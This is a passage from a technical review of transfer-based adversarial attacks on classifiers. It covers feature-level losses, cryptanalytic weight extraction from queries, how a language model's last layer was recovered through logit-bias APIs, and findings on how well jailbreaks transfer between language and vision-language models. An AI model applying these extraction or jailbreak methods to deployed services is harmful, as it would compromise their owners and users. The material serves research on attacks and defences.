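FIA and ILA both push the features in one fixed direction because their losses are linear in the features. In the ILA example, the gradient with respect to the features is (−2, −1) at every step. *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* (2025) similarly argues that the many pixel-space steps of existing feature-level attacks amount to a single step in feature space. It instead changes the features directly several times, guided by their importance, and then searches for pixels that produce those features.

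### Separating shared features from the surrogate's own

FIA uses masks to test whether a feature is stable on the surrogate, which is only indirect evidence that another model uses it. *Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents the Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA), which tries to separate features specific to the surrogate from those that other models are likely to share.

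BFA keeps FIA's general form, a weighted sum of activations, but computes the weights from different pictures. According to the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues, it runs an ordinary iterative attack on the surrogate and uses the pictures produced along the way. Roughly, these partly altered pictures x₁, x₂, … replace the masked copies x ⊙ Mₙ in FIA's formula. The ordinary attack presumably disrupts the features that matter most to the surrogate first, so those that still support the correct class later on are better candidates for shared features. BFA also changes FIA's loss to treat activations that support the correct class differently from those that count against it. Wang and colleagues attribute BFA's results, the best among the alternative losses they compared, to this treatment of features.

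### Why middle layers, and how to choose one

The choice of layer matters a great deal for all these losses. Most supporters recommend the middle of the network. They hypothesize that early layers detect general patterns only weakly related to the class, middle layers hold the concepts that any good classifier for the task needs, and final layers process those concepts in a way specific to one model. A change in the middle should therefore carry over to other models, while a change near the output exploits processing specific to the surrogate.

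Inkawhich and colleagues found that the success rate of targeted attacks rose with layer depth, peaked at an intermediate layer, and fell towards the output. They interpret the peak as the point where features stop being specific to the task and start being specific to the model. This interpretation explains the curve, but proving it would require evidence other than the curve itself.

Huang and colleagues' results are a better test because they include the surrogate itself. When ResNet-18 was the surrogate and ILA started from a momentum attack, the best layer for fooling ResNet-18 was layer 6, the last one they tried, while the best layer for fooling each of the other three networks was layer 4. For the other three surrogates, too, the best layer for fooling the surrogate was later than the best layer for fooling any other model, as would be expected if late layers overfit to one model.

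Two results qualify the hypothesis, however. Sun and colleagues did well with shallow layers, although they had too little data to learn good deeper ones. Adding the output loss also improved Inkawhich and colleagues' multi-layer attack.

An attacker who cannot test on the target can use the surrogate alone to choose which layer to target. Huang and colleagues run ILA once for each candidate layer and measure how much it enlarges the feature change at every layer of the surrogate, using the ratio ‖d‖ / ‖d_b‖. The ratio often peaks at the layer ILA targets. They choose the latest layer that still shows a peak, which was layer 4 for ResNet-18.

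For three of the four surrogates, the rule picked the best layer for every target. For GoogLeNet, it picked layer 9 when layer 3 would have been better, but this raised the targets' accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points. With a different starting attack, the largest increase was 7.3 points.

An attacker with two models can choose a layer by using one model as the surrogate and the other as a stand-in for the target, trying each layer in turn, and keeping whichever works best. Inkawhich and colleagues used ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 this way to find combinations of up to five layers, then reused them against networks not used in the search. This approach makes sense only if the best layer depends on the surrogate and hardly at all on the target. In their earlier single-layer experiments, the curves for a given surrogate had the same shape whichever network they attacked, but those experiments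 covered only three convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet.

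## The case that outputs can reveal the internals: model extraction

An attacker with a surrogate cannot be sure that its features behave like the target's. If the attacker could recover the target's own weights from its outputs, they could compute the feature loss on a copy of the target instead. On this view, an attacker with enough resources could compute h(x) if a few assumptions hold. Most of the evidence comes from cryptographers, who treat the weights like a secret key and choose queries to recover them.

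### How bends in the scores reveal the weights

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As the input moves along a straight line, each score changes at a constant rate until some neuron switches between active and inactive, and then the rate changes abruptly. An attacker can find these changes with queries alone, by measuring the slope of a score at two points on the line. If the slopes differ, at least one neuron switches between them, and repeatedly halving the interval locates where the slope changes.

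Suppose a single first-layer neuron switches at x. The attacker queries x and two points a small step t away in opposite directions:

D(Δ) = [ f(x + tΔ) + f(x − tΔ) − 2f(x) ] / t = c · |w · Δ|

Here f is one score, Δ is the chosen direction, w contains the neuron's incoming weights, and c is a constant that depends on the layers above. The other neurons behave linearly near x, so their contributions cancel. This is another finite difference, but it measures the change in slope instead of the slope.

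For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(3x₁ + x₂ − 6) and enters the score with a weight of 2. At (2, 0), where the neuron switches, D is 6 in the direction (1, 0) and 2 in the direction (0, 1), so the first weight is three times as large as the second in magnitude. In the direction (1, 1), D is 8, the sum of the other two, so the weights have the same sign. If their signs were opposite, D would be 4. If the weights are taken to be 3 and 1, the bias must be −6, because the neuron's input is zero at (2, 0).

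These measurements fit (6, 2) with a bias of −12 equally well, and also (−3, −1) with a bias of 6. The copy's next layer can compensate for a wrong positive scale, but a wrong sign harms the copy's outputs because it makes the neuron active on the wrong side of the bend. An inactive neuron passes nothing on, so the attacker can find the sign by moving the input in the direction that changes the neuron's value most and checking on which side of the bend the score changes more.

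Once the attacker has the first layer, they can compute its activations for any input, treat those as the inputs to the second layer, and repeat the process for each later layer. If a neuron in the previous layer is inactive at a bend, the attacker can't recover the weight on its output there, so they have to combine weights from several bends. One bend might give the weights a, b and d, and another a, b and e. If the ratio of a to b is the same at both, the two bends probably belong to the same neuron, and the attacker now has four of its weights.

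### Extraction from exact scores

*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the strong assumptions behind these attacks. The target is a fully connected ReLU network, and the attacker knows the number and width of its layers. The attacker can submit any real-valued input. The service computes with 64-bit precision and returns the raw logits.

Under these conditions, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a digit classifier with one hidden layer and about 100,000 parameters in 2020, using about 3 million queries and less than an hour of computation. The main weakness was their search for the signs, whose running time could double with every extra neuron. In 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues published a polynomial-time method for finding the signs, so the running time grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. They tested it on a network with eight hidden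 layers of 256 neurons, but assumed that the attacker already knew every weight except for its sign.

That assumption hid a serious problem. When Foerster and colleagues ran the attack on a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, they could not recover the fourth layer within 36 hours, even when they were given the earlier layers.

Liu and colleagues found two problems with the older method. Suppose only two neurons are active in an early layer while three are active in a later one. Those three activations can change in only two independent ways, however the attacker moves the input, so the attacker has two equations for three unknown weights. In the fourth layer of one test network, only about 6% of the bends gave a unique answer. They intersected the sets of possible answers from different bends of the same neuron, and could then use at least 90% of the bends. The older method also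 mistook some neurons in deeper layers for neurons in the layer under attack, so they added tests to filter these out.

They presented the result at Eurocrypt 2026, and it was the first extraction of trained networks this deep from queries alone. On two networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, they recovered more than 99% of the weights that could affect the output. Because of the missing weights, one copy had all the weights needed for only 73% of the input space, and the other for only 75%. On a network with layers of 16 neurons, small numerical errors accumulated across layers and stopped the attack at the seventh.

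### Extraction from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels cannot measure a slope, so *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab et al., 2024) uses the shape of the decision boundary instead. The boundary between "dog" and "car" is flat where no neuron switches on or off, and bends where one does. The attacker starts with one input labeled "dog" and one labeled "car", repeatedly halves the distance between them to find a point on the boundary, and then follows the boundary until it bends. An earlier label-only attack worked only on networks with at most four neurons.

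Carlini and colleagues reported extracting all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden neurons, but this was not a black-box attack. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports that the experiments on trained networks found the signs by reading the networks' internal states. A later demonstration used only queries, but on an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons and specially constructed weights that made the signs easier to find.

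Ito and colleagues' method finds the signs without extra queries. At each bend, the attacker already knows the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary on both sides. On the side where the neuron is active, this direction includes a contribution from the neuron's own weights, so its alignment with those weights varies more from bend to bend. About 50 bends are usually enough to tell the two sides apart. In a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the method got 506 of 510 signs right when Ito and colleagues supplied everything else.

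They then ran the complete attack on four trained networks, two for handwritten digits and two for small pictures of clothing. The attack recovered every neuron except those active on at most 1% of random inputs. The copies gave the same labels as their targets on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs.

Those inputs were random noise, so the agreement rate does not directly measure the copy's accuracy on real pictures. The weights are better evidence. When each neuron's weights were scaled to length one, the largest error in any hidden neuron was less than 0.00001. The copied features should therefore be accurate on real pictures too, unless a picture activates one of the missing neurons.

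| Attack | What the attacker sees | Hidden layers | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020 | Raw scores | 1 of 128 neurons | 3 million | Network recovered |
| Liu and colleagues, digits | Raw scores | 8 of 8 neurons | 300 million | All needed weights on 75% of inputs |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Raw scores | 8 of 8 neurons | 930 million | All needed weights on 73% of inputs |
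| Ito and colleagues, four layers | Labels | 4 of 16 neurons | 5 billion | Same label on 98.5% and 100% of inputs |
| Ito and colleagues, six layers | Labels | 6 of 16 neurons | 106 billion | Same label on 99.7% and 99.9% of inputs |

### Neurons that almost never switch

All these methods rely on a neuron switching between active and inactive. Cryptographers call a neuron persistent if it is active for practically every input, and such a neuron never produces a bend that the attacker can find. It still contributes to the scores, unlike a neuron that is never active, and the attacker needs its weights to get any further.

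The same three researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo, studied this problem a year earlier in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). They trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer. For the neurons least likely to switch in each layer, the probability of switching fell exponentially with depth. An attacker who waits for every neuron to switch would therefore need exponentially many queries, although the 2024 label-only attack was supposed to run in polynomial time. Leaving out a persistent neuron doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers omitted one from the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth, the error shrank at first as they added bends and then levelled off.

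Their remedy uses the next layer. If a neuron is always active, its ReLU has no effect, so its weights merge with those of the next layer. The attacker can recover the merged weights from bends in that layer. If only one neuron is always active, the attacker learns its weights up to a constant factor. If several are, the attacker learns only mixtures of their weights and cannot separate them while the neurons stay active.

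Ito and colleagues tested this on networks with up to 13 persistent neurons in one layer and recovered the mixtures almost exactly, but they assumed that the attacker could locate bends without error. In 2026 they ran their complete label-only attack on four small networks that had no persistent neurons, so they did not test the remedy there.

### The distance to deployed models

The largest network in that 2026 attack has about 14,000 parameters. Caffenet, an old and fairly small image classifier, has about 4 million just in the connections between its last hidden layer and the class scores. Polynomial scaling does little to make the attack practical on networks of that size, because 16 neurons per layer already require 106 billion queries.

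The assumptions are as much of an obstacle as the size. Liu and colleagues searched for bends among inputs with values from −1,000 to 1,000, so that nearly all the neurons would switch somewhere in that range. An image service accepts only a limited range of pixel values, so many of those bends are out of reach. The values often come in 256 steps, which are too coarse for users to probe close to the remaining bends. Deployed services also tend to return probabilities for a few labels instead of 64-bit logits.

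*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) lists further obstacles for language models. The inputs are words or pieces of words, which an attacker cannot change by tiny amounts. The models use activation functions other than ReLU and contain components, such as attention, that the attacks cannot handle. They are also orders of magnitude larger than any network anyone has extracted.

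Cryptographers are trying to remove some of these restrictions. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses convolutional networks whose architecture the attacker does not know. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) takes another approach to label-only access, and *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) attacks a defence against extraction. An attacker who wants the features of a large commercial classifier today would still need a different method.

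### Which feature losses a copy can evaluate

Extraction recovers a network only up to changes that leave its outputs the same. This is consistent with the example of networks A and B, which give the same answer to every query but have different features. How much extraction reveals about a network's features depends on how many output-preserving changes a fixed architecture allows.

It does not allow arbitrary linear mixing of features, because the bends in the network's function greatly narrow the possibilities. If the first layer has the features ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), their sum bends along two lines, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. A single first-layer neuron can bend along only one, so the attacker can rule out the sum as a first-layer feature of the target.

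The bends do not determine the order of the neurons or their positive scales, and feature distances depend on the scales. Ito and colleagues choose the scales by convention, scaling each hidden neuron's incoming weights to length one. This convention turns network B into network A, so the attacker gets a definite distance, but it is wrong if the target is B.

Whether the difference in scale matters depends on the loss. If the attacker can match the guide's features exactly, the distance is zero on every scale. A Mahalanobis distance also stays the same, and the attacker can compute it by running ordinary pictures through the copy. FIA weights each activation by the gradient of the correct class's logit, and its attack direction doesn't change either, because multiplying an activation by ten divides its gradient by ten. Scale still matters if the attacker can only get close to the guide's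 features and the detector compares raw activations, because the attacker would have to guess which neurons count most in the detector's distance.

The copy's feature distances also leave out duplicate neurons, whose bends coincide, and neurons with no outgoing weight, which produce no bends.

With persistent neurons, the attacker's copy can differ from the target by more than a change of scale. Suppose the target has two such neurons, with activations p and q, and the attacker recovers p and p + q instead. Two candidate pictures have activations that differ from the guide's by (1, 0) and (1, −1). In the target, their squared distances to the guide are 1 and 2, so the first candidate is closer. In the copy, the differences become (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the squared distances become 2 and 1, so the second candidate is closer. Scaling the weights to length one would not generally correct this,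 but using a Mahalanobis distance would.

### The last hidden layer of a language model

An attacker may be able to recover the last hidden layer's features without extracting any of the layers below it. Only a linear map W lies between these features and the logits, so each query that returns the full logits gives one linear equation per logit. An attacker who knows W can solve for the features if there are at least as many independent equations as features.

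Language models easily meet the second condition because they compute a logit for every token in their vocabulary. The LLaMA models in Carlini and colleagues' comparison have 32,000 tokens and at most 8,192 features. The attacker also doesn't need to know W in advance. For example, a toy model might have two features, a and b, and three tokens with logits a, b and a + b. The third logit is the sum of the other two for every prompt, so all the answers lie on a plane. The attacker can see from enough answers that they span only two dimensions, and therefore that the model has two features. Any two independent directions in the plane then serve as coordinates for the features.

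For a real model, the attacker collects logits for more prompts than there are features, then uses a standard matrix decomposition to find the directions. This gives W multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix G. Solving the equations for a new prompt gives G⁻¹h(x), the true features up to a linear map. Matching logits can leave Caffenet's features far apart, but here it would also force the last hidden features to match.

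Euclidean distances remain uncertain because G can stretch the feature space. Carlini and colleagues show that, in principle, an attacker can narrow G down to a rotation or reflection, which would preserve every distance, but they have no efficient algorithm for this. They also suggest that an attacker might be able to recover G completely if the model's weights are stored in 4 or 8 bits, since only one version of W would fit the permitted values, though finding it could be very hard.

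No commercial service they knew of returned full logits. In early 2024, however, OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. An attacker could add a large bias B to four tokens at a time to push them into the top five, next to a reference token R. For each of the four, the difference in logits was

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

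where yᵢ and y_R are the returned log probabilities. Repeating this for other tokens filled in the rest of the list.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They found that ada has 1,024 features and babbage has 2,048. They estimated that the same attack on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would cost about $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Even if an interface hides the log probabilities, an attacker who can still set biases can find each logit by checking which token ranks first. The best method takes 3.7 queries per logit. An interface without biases would stop this particular attack.

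Even with the 2024 interface, optimising a feature loss would have taken many queries. Reading babbage's 2,048 features for one input takes about 512 queries, since each query returns four logits. If a similar model accepted images, a single NES step with 50 loss values would need about 25,600 queries, compared with 50 for an output loss.

Image classifiers usually have too few classes for this approach. Inception-v3, for example, has 2,048 features in its last hidden layer but only 1,000 classes. An attacker would have to recover the layers below to get such a model's features, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond a single layer.

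## Do a surrogate's features stand in for the target's?

An attacker who cannot extract the target's features has to compute a feature loss on a surrogate and hope that the resulting image affects the target in the same way. This may not work, because networks with equal outputs can have different features. Gupta and colleagues proved that a perturbation added directly to one network's activations will normally have little effect on another network, even if their outputs are identical. Their proof doesn't cover feature-level attacks, which change the image instead. Benchmarks show that the newest feature losses often fool other models, while older ones do hardly better than an ordinary output loss.

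### Adding one perturbation to two sets of features

The theorem uses the equal-output construction described earlier. Here, the target's H features are a rotation or reflection of the surrogate's. The surrogate's score is w · h(x), where w contains the weights of its last layer.

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the surrogate's activations, which changes its score by w · δ. The most effective δ of a given length points along w. Adding the same δ to the target's activations changes its score by w · Qδ, where the matrix Q describes the rotation. The ratio of the two effects is

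R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. With two features and a rotation of 60 degrees, the target's score changes half as much as the surrogate's. At 90 degrees it does not change at all, and at 180 degrees it moves the wrong way by the full amount.

If the rotation is random, R is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the perturbation pushes the target's score the wrong way half the time. The average size of R is about

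√( 2 / (πH) )

because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. For H = 512 this is 3.5%. A much larger effect is very unlikely, since the probability that R is at least t in size is no more than 2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). With 512 features, the perturbation has less than one chance in 10,000 of keeping even a fifth of its effect.

Gupta and colleagues then tested ten ResNet18 networks that differed only in the random seed used for training. Each classified about 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. For 20 pictures of one class, they searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign them all to another chosen class. Perturbations added to the pixels worked on new networks about as well as on the original ones, or slightly less well. Perturbations added to the activations of a hidden layer fooled the original networks but rarely the new ones.

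Searching for a perturbation that worked on up to seven networks at once did not help, nor did allowing larger perturbations. Perturbations at the earliest layer tested occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks' features had not yet diverged much there.

### The target computes its own features

A remote attacker can only send the target a picture, and the target computes its own features from it. The change to the picture therefore needs to have a similar effect in the surrogate and the target, but their features don't need to use the same coordinates.

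Suppose the surrogate's features are (1, 1) for the original picture and (2, 0) for the guide picture. The target stores the same information rotated by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (b, −a). Its features are therefore (1, −1) for the original and (0, −2) for the guide. The squared distance between the two pictures' features is 2 in both networks.

A feature-level attacker changes the picture until the surrogate's features are (1.8, 0.2). The target computes (0.2, −1.8) for the new picture. The squared distance to the guide is 0.08 in both networks, so the attack transfers perfectly. An attacker who could write to the target's activations might instead add the surrogate's feature difference, the guide's features minus the original picture's, which is (2, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1). This would move the target's features from (1, −1) to (2, −2) and increase the squared distance from 2 to 4.

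In the exact setting of the theorem, feature matching would transfer perfectly because rotations preserve distances. ILA would also transfer perfectly because its loss is an inner product between two feature changes, which rotations also preserve. The same is true of FIA because its weights adjust to any invertible linear change.

This is not strong evidence for feature-level attacks, since the theorem assumes that both networks compute the same function. A real surrogate gives different outputs from its target on some pictures, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

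### Results for language and vision-language models

Gupta and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, inputs that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Jailbreaks made of optimised vectors mostly failed to transfer between independently developed language models, but they transferred between versions of one Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on different data.

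Two similarity measures help explain the difference. The average cosine similarity between two models' features for the same text was above 0.9 for the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for the independent models. Centred kernel alignment compares how two models arrange a set of inputs relative to one another, ignoring rotations. It ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for the independent models, so some of them arranged ordinary texts in much the same way but in different coordinates. This agreement is useful to a feature-level attacker, although the measurements did not include adversarial inputs.

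In vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, changing the input does not always produce an attack that transfers from surrogate to target. Gupta and colleagues found that text jailbreaks transferred between such models, though success on individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. Earlier, in 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues and Rando and colleagues had separately found that image jailbreaks hardly transferred. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the adapter that many of these models use to convert a picture's features into vectors for the language model, because different adapters produce very different vectors. When they optimised perturbations after the adapter, the perturbations did transfer.

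Altered pictures can still mislead closed commercial models. Three such models described the altered picture of a panda as a dog. Making a model misdescribe one picture is probably easier than finding a picture that makes it comply with any harmful request. Gupta and colleagues note that the earlier successful picture attacks differed from the failed ones in this and other ways. Some attacks aimed only for toxic output in general, and others changed what the picture visibly showed. It is unclear which difference mattered most.

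### Feature losses in a common benchmark

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows a direct comparison between feature losses and output losses. They computed every attack in the table below on ResNet-50, using the same 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures and a bound of 16 brightness levels, and tested the altered pictures on eight ordinary classifiers and five defences.

The baseline, MI-FGSM, uses an ordinary output loss with momentum. OPS also uses an output loss, but combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image.

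The published averages include ResNet-50 itself, on which all five attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time. The individual results for ILA, FIA and BFA average 39.4%, 41.0% and 71.1%, which differ slightly from the published averages. The last four columns below use the individual results and leave out ResNet-50.

| Attack | Loss | Published average | All 12 other models | 3 convolutional networks | 4 vision transformers | 5 defences |
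|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Output | 38.3% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| ILA | Feature | 37.7% | 34.5% | 55.6% | 25.1% | 29.4% |
| FIA | Feature | 38.6% | 36.2% | 59.1% | 24.7% | 31.8% |
| BFA | Feature | 71.6% | 68.9% | 90.4% | 73.5% | 52.3% |
| OPS | Output | 91.2% | 90.4% | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% |

ILA and FIA outperform the baseline mainly on other convolutional networks. They gain only about two points on vision transformers and almost nothing against the defences. The surrogate, ResNet-50, is also convolutional, so its features seem to stand in better for those of similar networks.

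BFA does much better on every group, which suggests that the choice of features matters more than simply using a feature loss. Two variants of FIA, which mainly change how it weights the activations, support the same conclusion, with averages of about 50% and 60%.

The adversarially trained model mislabelled 40% to 50% of the pictures under nearly every gradient-based attack in the benchmark, including very weak ones. It would probably make many of these mistakes on unaltered pictures too.

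OPS shows that an attacker who wants a wrong label can do very well without a feature loss. Feature losses could still be useful despite the comparison with BFA, because an attacker could combine one with transformed copies. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing different categories of attack for this reason. Attacks that average gradients over many copies also need more computation.

An attacker can also make an output-loss attack more successful by using more surrogates. Attacking four convolutional networks together raised success on the vision transformers from 22.8% to 54.4%. By contrast, adding networks didn't help Gupta and colleagues' attacks on activations.

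The results also depend on the surrogate. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) tested BFA with three surrogates under the same bound. BFA's average success on four vision transformers was 82.5% with ResNet-152, 72.8% with ResNet-50 and 61.7% with VGG-16. VGG-16 had been an especially good surrogate in the experiments that introduced FIA, so the best choice seems to depend on the attack and the target.

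Shaar and colleagues' own attack uses an output loss and changes the compressed code from which an image generator reconstructs the picture. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled the other ordinary classifiers 88.7% of the time, compared with 82.2% for BFA. However, it penalises changes above 16 brightness levels rather than forbidding them. The reported image quality corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels, so the attack had more freedom to alter the image than BFA did.

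### Aiming for a chosen label

Untargeted success is a weak test of whether an attacker can move the target's features near those of a guide image, because the features only have to move far enough to produce any wrong label. A targeted attack is a closer test because the target has to assign the image to a particular class.

Wang and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They conclude that attacks on intermediate features consistently beat attacks on logits, but their results don't support this.

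| Attack | What it does | Published average | Without ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFM | Mixes in features from clean pictures | 37.7% | 32.4% |
| Logit attack | Raises the chosen class's logit | 14.8% | 11.2% |
| Logit margin attack | Adjusts the logits in the output loss | 14.5% | 11.0% |
| FFT | Strengthens features of the chosen class | 13.3% | 6.3% |
| BFA | Weights features by importance | 4.3% | 2.5% |

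Only CFM clearly beats the two logit attacks. It randomly mixes features of clean images into the surrogate's hidden layers while the attack runs, so the perturbation has to work despite this interference. This changes how the surrogate processes the attacked image, but it does not set a target for the image's features. An attacker can use CFM with an output loss, so its success is not good evidence for feature losses.

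FFT is closer to Inkawhich and colleagues' feature losses. It starts from an existing adversarial image, strengthens features that support the chosen class and suppresses those of the original class. It succeeded 97.3% of the time on ResNet-50 but only 6.3% of the time on other models, which looks like overfitting to the surrogate. BFA, the best of the feature losses in the untargeted table, succeeded only 24.8% of the time even on ResNet-50, probably because it was designed for untargeted attacks.

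L2T had the best targeted average in the benchmark, at 56.6%, or 53.0% without ResNet-50. It learns which image transformations to apply at each step and needs no feature loss. For targeted attacks too, transforming the image worked better than any of the feature losses Wang and colleagues tested.

This does not rule out a better feature loss. Inkawhich and colleagues' multi-layer attack, which also used cross-entropy, reached 57.9% between one pair of similar convolutional networks, whereas the benchmark averages include vision transformers and defences. CFM, for example, reached 54.7% on the three other convolutional networks but only 0.2% on the adversarially trained model.

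### A wrong label is not proof of shared features

These benchmarks record the target's labels, not its features. An image can fool both networks even if it affects their hidden layers very differently.

Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, attacked classifiers that have no learned image features. These classifiers use histograms of oriented gradients, which are hand-designed counts of edge directions in each part of a picture. They computed the perturbations on VGG-16 with an output loss and bounds of 4 and 8 brightness levels. The perturbations reduced the histogram-based classifiers' accuracy by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value.

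Memorisation may explain part of the drop more simply. The classifiers had trained on clean versions of the same pictures, so they may have memorised details that almost any change would disturb. They were also poor classifiers, with accuracies between 23% and 41% on clean pictures they had not trained on.

The surrogate's particular features may matter less here. The single-step attack, which moves every pixel once by the full amount, did more damage than PGD to every traditional classifier, although PGD is usually stronger against neural networks. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD adapts too closely to VGG-16, while a single step makes cruder changes that also disturb edges.

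A researcher with full access to both networks could test feature transfer directly by computing the picture x′ on the surrogate, passing it through the target, and checking whether ‖h_t(x′) − h_t(x_g)‖ decreases, where h_t is the target's features. The result would matter most to an attacker trying to evade a detector that uses hidden-layer activations.

### Similar gradients

Attacks should transfer better between models whose losses rise in similar directions. For a small change δ to the picture, the target's loss L_t changes by about

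∇L_t · δ

If the attacker moves a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient ∇L_s, the target's loss rises by ε · ‖∇L_t‖ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between ∇L_s and the target's gradient ∇L_t. Moving the same distance along ∇L_t would raise the loss by ε · ‖∇L_t‖, so the surrogate gives the attacker a fraction cos θ of the largest possible increase.

This is the same kind of ratio as in Gupta and colleagues' theorem, but here the directions are changes to pixels. Suppose the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4) and the attacker takes a small step along it. If the target's gradient is (4, 3), the cosine between the two gradients is 24/25 = 0.96, so to first order the step changes the target's loss almost as much as an equally long step along the target's own gradient would. If the target's gradient is (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and the step has no first-order effect on the target's loss.

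*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) measured this cosine for pairs of models, averaging over 1,000 ImageNet images. It compared ordinary models with robust ones, which are trained to withstand adversarial examples. The gradients of robust targets were more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even when the robust models had very different architectures and sizes. Robust surrogates also worked better against these targets, as expected from their more similar gradients.

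Djilani and colleagues used the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, so the evidence covers only output losses. With a feature loss, the attacker follows the surrogate's gradient, J_sᵀ(h_s(x′) − h_s(x_g)), but reducing the target's feature loss would require the target's gradient, J_tᵀ(h_t(x′) − h_t(x_g)), omitting a factor of two from both. Each J contains the derivatives of that model's features with respect to the pixels.

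Both results have one number per pixel value, so a researcher could compare them even if the models have different numbers of features. Two models could have similar cross-entropy gradients but quite different feature gradients, for the same reason that they can produce equal scores from different features.

The cosine also describes only a small step from one picture. The target's gradient may change direction over a longer attack, so the smoothness of the target's loss matters too.

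### Do robust models make better surrogates?

Researchers agree that a robust surrogate is usually better against a robust target, but they disagree about ordinary targets.

Djilani and colleagues compared an ordinary and a robust version of the same network as surrogates, limiting pixel changes to 4 brightness levels. Against an ordinary target, the ordinary surrogate's success rate was 35 percentage points higher on average. Against robust targets, the robust surrogate's success rate was about 6 points higher. One attack, which randomly varies the surrogate during the attack, fooled a very robust vision transformer 8.2% of the time with the robust surrogate and 0.5% with the ordinary one. A well-chosen surrogate helped considerably, but most attacks still failed.

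*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) reports the same pattern with nine attacks and 181 models. Its robust surrogates had three levels of robustness, so the table below gives ranges.

*Defense That Attacks* reports a different result. Its experiments used eight surrogates, sixteen targets and a momentum attack limited to changes of 16 brightness levels. Robust surrogates did better than ordinary ones against both robust and ordinary targets, but the difference was much smaller against ordinary targets. The table shows the share of altered pictures that the targets mislabelled.

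| Experiment | Ordinary target, ordinary surrogate | Ordinary target, robust surrogate | Robust target, ordinary surrogate | Robust target, robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 77.4% | 20.7–28.2% | 14.8% | 19.4–21.3% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet | 57.4% | 29.6–32.4% | 30.0% | 31.8–32.7% |
| *Defense That Attacks*, ImageNet | 67.1% | 73.4% | 51.9% | 86.8% |

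These figures include mistakes the models make without any attack. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests, the robust ImageNet models already mislabelled 28.3% of unaltered pictures, so even the best robust surrogate raised the error rate by only about four percentage points on average.

The difference in bounds may explain part of the disagreement. Fenaux and colleagues allowed changes of 4 brightness levels on ImageNet, a quarter of the limit in *Defense That Attacks*. Perturbations computed on robust models may need to be larger to fool an ordinary one. The training methods also differed. *Defense That Attacks* used a form of adversarial training that takes less compute, while Djilani and colleagues chose some of the most robust public models. Earlier research found that slightly robust models make good surrogates, so the amount of robustness may matter. An experiment that varied the bound and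 the training separately could test both explanations.

More robust surrogates did not reliably work better against robust targets. Fenaux and colleagues used each of ten CIFAR-10 models, which varied in robustness, as a surrogate to attack the other robust models. A surrogate's robustness was at most moderately correlated with its success, and the correlation was positive for some attacks and negative for others.

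An attacker who knows whether the target is robust can choose a suitable surrogate, so the target's owner might benefit from keeping this secret. Fenaux and colleagues modelled the choice as a game between attacker and owner and found that secrecy helped only slightly. Revealing whether the target was robust raised the expected error rate by at most about one percentage point, and it made no difference in 7 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset.

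## Combining surrogate features with target queries, and what each route costs

An attacker can use a surrogate to find candidate changes to the picture, then query the target to see which ones help. This can take far fewer queries than an attack without a surrogate, and unlike in a pure transfer attack, the attacker can see when the target gives a wrong label. The attacker still can't see the target's hidden features.

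### The Adversarial Eigen Attack

Zhou, Cui and colleagues, in *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models*, split the target's gradient into a part that the attacker can calculate and a part that takes queries. They treat the target's probability for the correct class y as if it were a function of the surrogate's features:

f_y(x) = g̃(h_s(x))

The attacker knows h_s. The function g̃, which turns the surrogate's features into the target's probability, is unknown. By the chain rule,

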